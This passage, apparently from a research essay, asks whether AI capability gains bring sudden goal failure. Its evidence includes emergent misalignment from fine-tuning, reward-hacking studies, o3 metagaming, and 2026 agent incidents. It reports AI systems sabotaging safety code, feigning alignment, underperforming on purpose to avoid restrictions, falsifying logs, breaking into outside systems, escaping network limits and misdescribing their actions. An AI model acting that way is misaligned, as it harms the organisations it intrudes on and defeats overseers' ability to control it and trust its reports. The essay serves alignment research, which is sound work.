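The scoring threshold can create a jump, as all-or-nothing scores do elsewhere. If a model's average alignment score fell steadily from 60 to 20, with individual answers varying around it by a standard deviation of 10, the share of answers scoring below 30 would be about 0.1% at an average of 60, 16% at 40 and 84% at 20. A judge that uses few distinct scores can make this worse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

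Nadaf instead measured how much more probable the model found a misaligned answer than an aligned one. This preference changes smoothly and can show the effect of a single training step. The first step on insecure code shifted it towards the misaligned answers, by slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. Prompts on which the preference shifted more at the first step also tended to show larger shifts later, and this relation was equally strong at steps 20 and 375. On this evidence, the link between learning to write insecure code and the broader shift towards misaligned answers exists from the start rather than forming later.

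But a first step on ordinary, harmless chat moved the preference further than a first step on insecure code. Much of the early movement therefore has nothing to do with bad intentions. The judged answers also did not reproduce the original control result. Models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code. The study has one author and covers one model, and its ordinary behavioural test does not support the conclusion supported by its most sensitive measure.

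These results make it plausible that behaviour changed suddenly in some runs, especially the DeepSeek run that deteriorated after step 8. The evidence that a distinct internal transition causes the change is weaker. A convincing test would repeat the rank-1 experiment at several learning rates, plot the results against training loss as well as steps, and score the same checkpoints with a continuous measure. If the turn and the change in behaviour still coincided across many seeds, the choice of settings would be unlikely to explain it.

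### A persona the model already had

The speed of the change does not show what the model has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why such narrow data generalize so broadly. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a consistent pattern of character and behaviour, that the model had already learned from human writing.

Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the ones that had changed most. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such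 answers in the misaligned models. Several other influential features concern sarcasm.

On this account, a villainous character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its behaviour. This would explain why the educational control matters, since a teacher who displays flawed code is a different character from a programmer who slips it to a customer. It also fits the finding that some reasoning models, after being rewarded for wrong answers, sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

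In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

How far a behaviour spreads also depends on which role the model is playing when it learns the behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained to behave in a certain way while a prompt gave them a role, such as "Playful Mentor". The behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions if earlier training had made the model's responses in that role more like its default ones.

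The persona features were also an earlier warning sign than the behavioural test. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when between 25 and 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject. These results compare different mixtures of data, not successive moments in one run, but they show that a behavioural score can stay flat while a model's values change internally, as it can when skills change.

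A related risk is that a new persona appears only in some contexts. Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, covers a wider range of cases in which narrow training leads to broad changes. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour. A model learns an inductive backdoor through generalization, without training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. An ordinary goal score would miss this behaviour unless the test happened to include the trigger.

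### Other explanations of the change

The persona account resembles what Ahuja and colleagues found in grammar networks, which switched between two rules they already contained. The alternative is that fine-tuning gives the model a new objective, as in the "replaced" failure. If so, the model should pursue that objective in most situations and by whatever means are available, whereas a model that sometimes adopts a persona should behave erratically.

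The behaviour so far looks more like a character than an objective. Even on the eight selected questions, only about one in five of GPT-4o's answers counted as misaligned. Wang and colleagues also found that the mix of bad behaviour depended on the training set. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Most of the tests record a model's answers to questions, which are weak evidence of what it would work towards over a long task.

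Still, emergent misalignment can involve more than playing a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares it with training that teaches a model to play a character. Character training often left the model's internal representation of what is true almost unchanged, while emergent misalignment shifted it broadly, including on subjects far from the harmful training data. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is only acting, though it does not show that the model acquired a new objective.

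Fine-tuning might also cause these shifts by damaging what the model learned earlier. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's general ability to represent distinct characters and keep them apart. Zhang and colleagues discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the results of earlier training. If safety training is overwritten, some harmful behaviour would be a return to patterns from before it. In their larger test sets, the questions that the pre-trained model answered worse also tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, but the correlation was only about 0.3, so forgetting can explain at most part of the result.

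To test whether a group of persona directions causes broad misalignment, Nadaf blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on, so it had no narrow lesson to generalize. The experiment therefore does not show that the persona causes the lesson to spread from one subject to others. When Nadaf added the same directions to a model without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, which is better evidence that the directions can produce the broad behaviour.

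### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well would fit the training data just as well as a broadly malicious one. Yet according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), later work by Soligo and colleagues found that different harmful datasets lead models towards a shared representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss.

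That would fit the preference for simplicity in singular learning theory if "behave badly" takes less precision to specify than "behave badly about medicine and well about everything else". Nadaf looked for one possible sign of such simplicity, directions along which the loss is unusually flat, and found none. The loss rose more steeply along the persona directions than along random ones. The broad solution may have an advantage for another reason, such as the amount of pre-training text that already supports it.

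Developers can influence this advantage. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers of a model at a time. Unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three, even when the models had learned the narrow behaviour equally well. Ordinary precautions, such as a penalty on large parameters, made little difference to how far the unsafe behaviour spread.

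### Values that generalize too well

In these experiments, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code taught it a fairly specific skill, but the attitude it learned generalized widely to unrelated subjects. Nothing suggests that the model became more competent in those subjects. This result is a problem for the goal-failure claim if the claim rests on the idea that values inherently generalize less well than skills.

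The same tendency can help developers. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. The misalignment almost disappeared, so training in one subject changed the model's behaviour in others. This gives some support to Millidge's expectation that values will generalize a long way, although the model was returning to earlier good behaviour, which is easier than learning it for the first time.

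Soares's argument needs only the absence of a strong pull towards the intended objective. Emergent misalignment is compatible with that, even though the values involved spread beyond the domain where the system learned them. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, ordinary GPT-4o and a version without safety training were about equally misaligned, so the earlier safety training had evidently not created a strong pull back towards the intended behaviour. The persona account also suggests how a capable system's values could change quickly, since the model would only have to switch to a character it could already play.

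But training on examples of bad conduct caused the change in these models, whereas Soares expects the intended goal to fail as a system becomes competent in new domains, even if none of its training rewards bad conduct. To test that, researchers would have to teach a well-behaved model a new skill from good examples, much as in the imagined two-stage experiment with the mouse.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to that design. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the answer with the most votes or the one with the fewest. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some. The researchers did not measure whether the models became better at chemistry or anything else, so forgetting could explain the result. The experiment therefore does not show that a gain in competence caused the loss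 of alignment.

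## Reward hacking and the behaviour of frontier models

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic tracked both a new ability and alignment in the same training run, so their study comes closest to testing the two claims together. The ability was reward hacking, which means getting a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task the grader is supposed to check.

### A model learns to cheat

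In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pre-trained model knowledge of ways to fool graders, through invented documents in some runs and hints in its instructions in others. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that could be cheated in these ways. During training, they also tested the model on unrelated matters, such as whether it would frame a colleague or disrupt a system that monitored it.

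Misalignment rose sharply on all of these tests when the model learned to cheat. When the researchers later asked it to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

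When the researchers then presented hacking as acceptable in the training instructions, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75 to 90% lower. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, eight from an automated auditor that draws the model into varied scenarios and two from staged situations at work. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to hack, and it rose as the hacking began. But models that hacked under instructions describing it as acceptable finished with scores very similar to those of models that never hacked.

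### A new goal or a bad character

On one reading, learning a new way to get reward also changed the model's goals, giving it a general aim of getting what it wants regardless of what its developers intended. This would be the "replaced" failure. The timing fits this reading, and so does the range of bad behaviour, since nobody had rewarded the model for framing colleagues.

On the other reading, rewarding bad conduct in training brought out a bad character in the model, as in the persona account of fine-tuning on insecure code. This could happen whether or not the model's skills had improved.

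The inoculation result favours the bad-character reading. Models trained with and without instructions permitting them to cheat learned the same exploits and used them nearly all the time, so the skill alone cannot explain why only the models without permission became broadly misaligned. A defender of the goal-change reading could reply that the instructions changed which goal the model learned. A model with permission to cheat can learn "do what the instructions allow", while a model without it has to learn something closer to "get the score anyway". Both would hack equally well. On this account, a new solution can still bring a new goal, but the goal depends on the circumstances of training rather than on the skill.

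A second experiment by Jose and Stastny gives more direct evidence that the values a model picks up while learning a skill depend on what it already associates with that skill. They trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents in which reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. The ordinary model did not associate hacking with consequentialism, and learning to hack barely changed its answers to ethical questions. When the model was trained on the documents first, learning to hack made it give consequentialist reasons much more often.

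Removing an association was harder. Another set of about 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged, but its stated opinion was evidently a poor guide to what it would learn from hacking. When it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Part of the difference was there before reinforcement learning started, because the documents had already made the model behave worse on one of the ten measures.

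The timing of the rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, at least in this replication. In training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the method reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, and Jose and Stastny note that their models stopped changing once almost every attempt was a hack. Something similar should hold before hacking begins, when nearly every attempt fails. Most of the learning therefore happens during the switch to hacking, so anything else the training changes will tend to change then too. The curves are good evidence that learning to hack caused the misalignment, but do not show that the model reorganised itself at that moment.

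Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. One team trained several open models to hack reliably but found misalignment only in some models and tests, and saw no clear benefit from inoculation. Another trained two large open models on a much more varied set of exploitable tasks. The models hacked often but showed almost no misalignment on tests that did not involve a score. Even when told that hacking was completely unacceptable, they kept hacking and did not become broadly misaligned. Neither reading predicts this result without further assumptions, such as that a model that learns many separate tricks has less reason to take on a single character that explains them all.

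### Whether competence rose too

The skill that suddenly improved in these experiments was narrow. The researchers had already used documents or hints to tell the models how to fool the graders, so training mainly changed how often the models did so. Under Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, the models were probably capable of hacking from the start.

Neither result depends on a rise in general competence. The models' bad conduct spread to new domains without any new competence spreading with it. Jose and Stastny measured hacking and misalignment, but passing deliberately wrong tests does not show that a model has become better at programming. The misalignment tests required only holding conversations and writing emails, which the models could already do.

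A researcher could fill this gap by testing the same checkpoints on an honest skill the training doesn't cover, such as translation or geometry. If scores on that skill jumped when alignment fell, even under inoculation, the results would support the goal-failure claim. If the scores stayed flat, the experiment would be a case of emergent misalignment with a different kind of training data.

### Checkpoints from the training of o3

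*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post OpenAI released in March 2026, reports measurements of its reasoning model o3 as the model became more capable in general. The measurements cover part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. In the post, "metagaming" means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given.

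Over this stretch of training, the model went from writing that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to doing so in 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. In one test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it can falsify. The model increasingly reasoned about oversight and reward in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and fluctuated, with no significant net change.

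OpenAI also ran two tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking study and found no misaligned answers and no sign of the "bad boy persona" that Wang and colleagues had reported. This is some evidence that general gains in capability do not bring a villainous character. It does not contradict the reward-hacking study, because successful hacking remained very rare throughout this part of o3's training.

The changes between the last of these checkpoints and the released model were larger, and they went in different directions. The percentages in the table are shares of test samples.

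| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the apparent success of safety training in the first row came from the model learning to be honest for good reasons or learning not to write down its reasoning about the grader. The results in the second row got worse over the same period.

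### Siding with the grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published a test that does not rely on what a model writes about its reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards when someone else with authority wants the opposite. This is a distinguishing situation in which the proxy goal is the grader's approval.

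The researchers make two copies of a checkpoint and train them on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and measure how often each uses the first style. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate minus the second's, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points. A model that always used the style it had learned graders reward would have a gap of 100, one that always used the leadership's preferred style would have −100, and one that ignored both preferences would have zero.

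The gap tended to grow across several checkpoints of o3's capability training. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. A similar trend appeared in one test of honesty, where the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Describing graders in the documents as rewarding honesty rather than task completion strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but made little difference for the early checkpoint.

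Of the studies on advanced models, this one comes closest to recording a change of goal during training, because it uses situations that distinguish between goals and tests more than one checkpoint. It describes an upward trend, not a jump. It gives no competence scores alongside the gaps, so it cannot show whether the gaps grew fastest when the model improved fastest. This part of o3's training also came before safety training, so the model had less of an intended goal to lose. The result shows that a proxy goal can strengthen during capability training, which is only part of the goal-failure claim.

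The method also bears on the dispute about reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to hack. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The hacking models that showed almost no broad misalignment despite varied training were built on the same two base models, and appear to be the same models. If so, training can make a model pursue its score much more strongly without making it broadly misaligned, and a test that looks only for broad misalignment would miss the change.

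### Restraints that lose to incentives

Soares expects instrumental incentives to override trained restraints. The closest evidence comes from studies in 2024 and 2025 in which models sometimes deceived or worked against their developers to preserve their existing preferences. In a related case, the released o3 deliberately underperformed on a test. OpenAI judged that it did so at least partly to avoid restrictions on its deployment or capabilities, and the behaviour persisted when researchers varied the test in many ways.

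That test had two versions, one in which a high score would block deployment and one in which a low score would. During capability training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the first version, which gave it a reason to underperform. The "overridden" reading predicts this kind of sensitivity to incentives, although the result concerns what the model wrote, not how often it broke a rule.

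The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model evidently had some grasp of the limit, but it also found an interpretation that allowed it to act. This suggests a weak understanding of the restraint as much as a strong incentive to break it.

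In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. A completed attack requires both willingness and skill, so these figures don't by themselves show that restraint weakens as models improve. The same results would appear if both newer models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in about 97%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that the models' awareness of the simulation might have affected their behaviour.

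### Agents that exceeded their authority

Several failures in 2026 happened outside simulations. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists further cases, including intrusions into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum.

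Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

These agents were highly competent and acted outside their limits, so the incidents look much more like failures of goals than of capability. METR's finding also fits the growth in grader-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. But each incident is a single observation of one system, so it does not show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done the same with the same skill. We would need to know that to tell whether a proxy was there all along or is new. The number of incidents also depends on how many agents a company runs and how closely it monitors them.

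GPT-6.1 Astra appears to be the case that most resembles the goal-failure claim. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but decided not to. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. In some tests it carried on without asking permission or described its actions inaccurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

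A more ordinary explanation is that training that rewarded persistence may have weakened restraint directly, because asking for permission is one way of stopping. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished, and described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope. If so, the failure came from what OpenAI rewarded and would have happened even without a general gain in competence. OpenAI has said it will investigate the cause and keep the same base model for later versions. If different training on that base produces an equally capable model that stays within scope, then greater capability does not necessarily bring the trade-off.

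### Better models and lower ratings

Claude Opus 5.5, released six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, is evidence in the other direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model performs much better than Opus 5, has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, and is much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries. If this is right, the model became more capable and also better at staying within its boundaries.

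Not every measure improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on pre-release tests, says that without the usual production safeguards the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared on those agent tests. A model can become better at staying within a user's instructions while becoming worse at refusing users with bad intentions, so no single score would represent both of these alignment properties well.

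The same document rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a worse rating than earlier models received. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as rating that model's risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, changed "very low" to "low".

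Anthropic attributes that change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The change does not mean that the company measured a loss of alignment. The ratings also combine a model's propensities with its ability to do harm unnoticed and the safeguards around it. A rating could therefore worsen with greater capability or improve with better monitoring, even if the model's goals stayed exactly the same.

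The argument behind the rating is also open to Soares's objection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely. One is experience with earlier Anthropic models, though the report acknowledges that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A sharp left turn would be such a change, and it would make experience with earlier models misleading. The other grounds, which include the company's direct alignment tests of the models, depend less on continuity from one model to the next.

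### Why a series of releases cannot show a transition

Successive releases can't be compared like checkpoints of one training run, because developers change the training data, the rewards and the safeguards between them. A difference in behaviour could come from any of these changes. The tests also change. Anthropic broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which makes the new results more informative but harder to compare with old ones.

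Comparing two finished models, even on identical tests, does not show how the score changed during training. If the older model scores 90 and the newer one 60, the newer model's score could have fallen steadily, dropped in a single day of training, or been 60 from the start because it never learned the restraint as well. Similarly, the steady rise in Epoch's index does not show how quickly any one model gained its skills.

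Released models are also a selected sample. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved worse than the company was willing to accept, so a graph of released models would leave out the case that someone looking for a sharp left turn would most want to see. Developers who withhold their worst-behaved models will make changes in behaviour look smoother in the public record than they were in training.

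The o3 studies show that a developer can measure alignment across checkpoints, but they cover an older model, and outside researchers cannot test its checkpoints themselves. The documents on the 2026 releases compare finished models rather than checkpoints. In its investigation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could fill this gap by scoring the model's checkpoints separately for persistence and for staying within scope. The scores could show whether restraint weakened as persistence grew, and whether it did so gradually or all at once.
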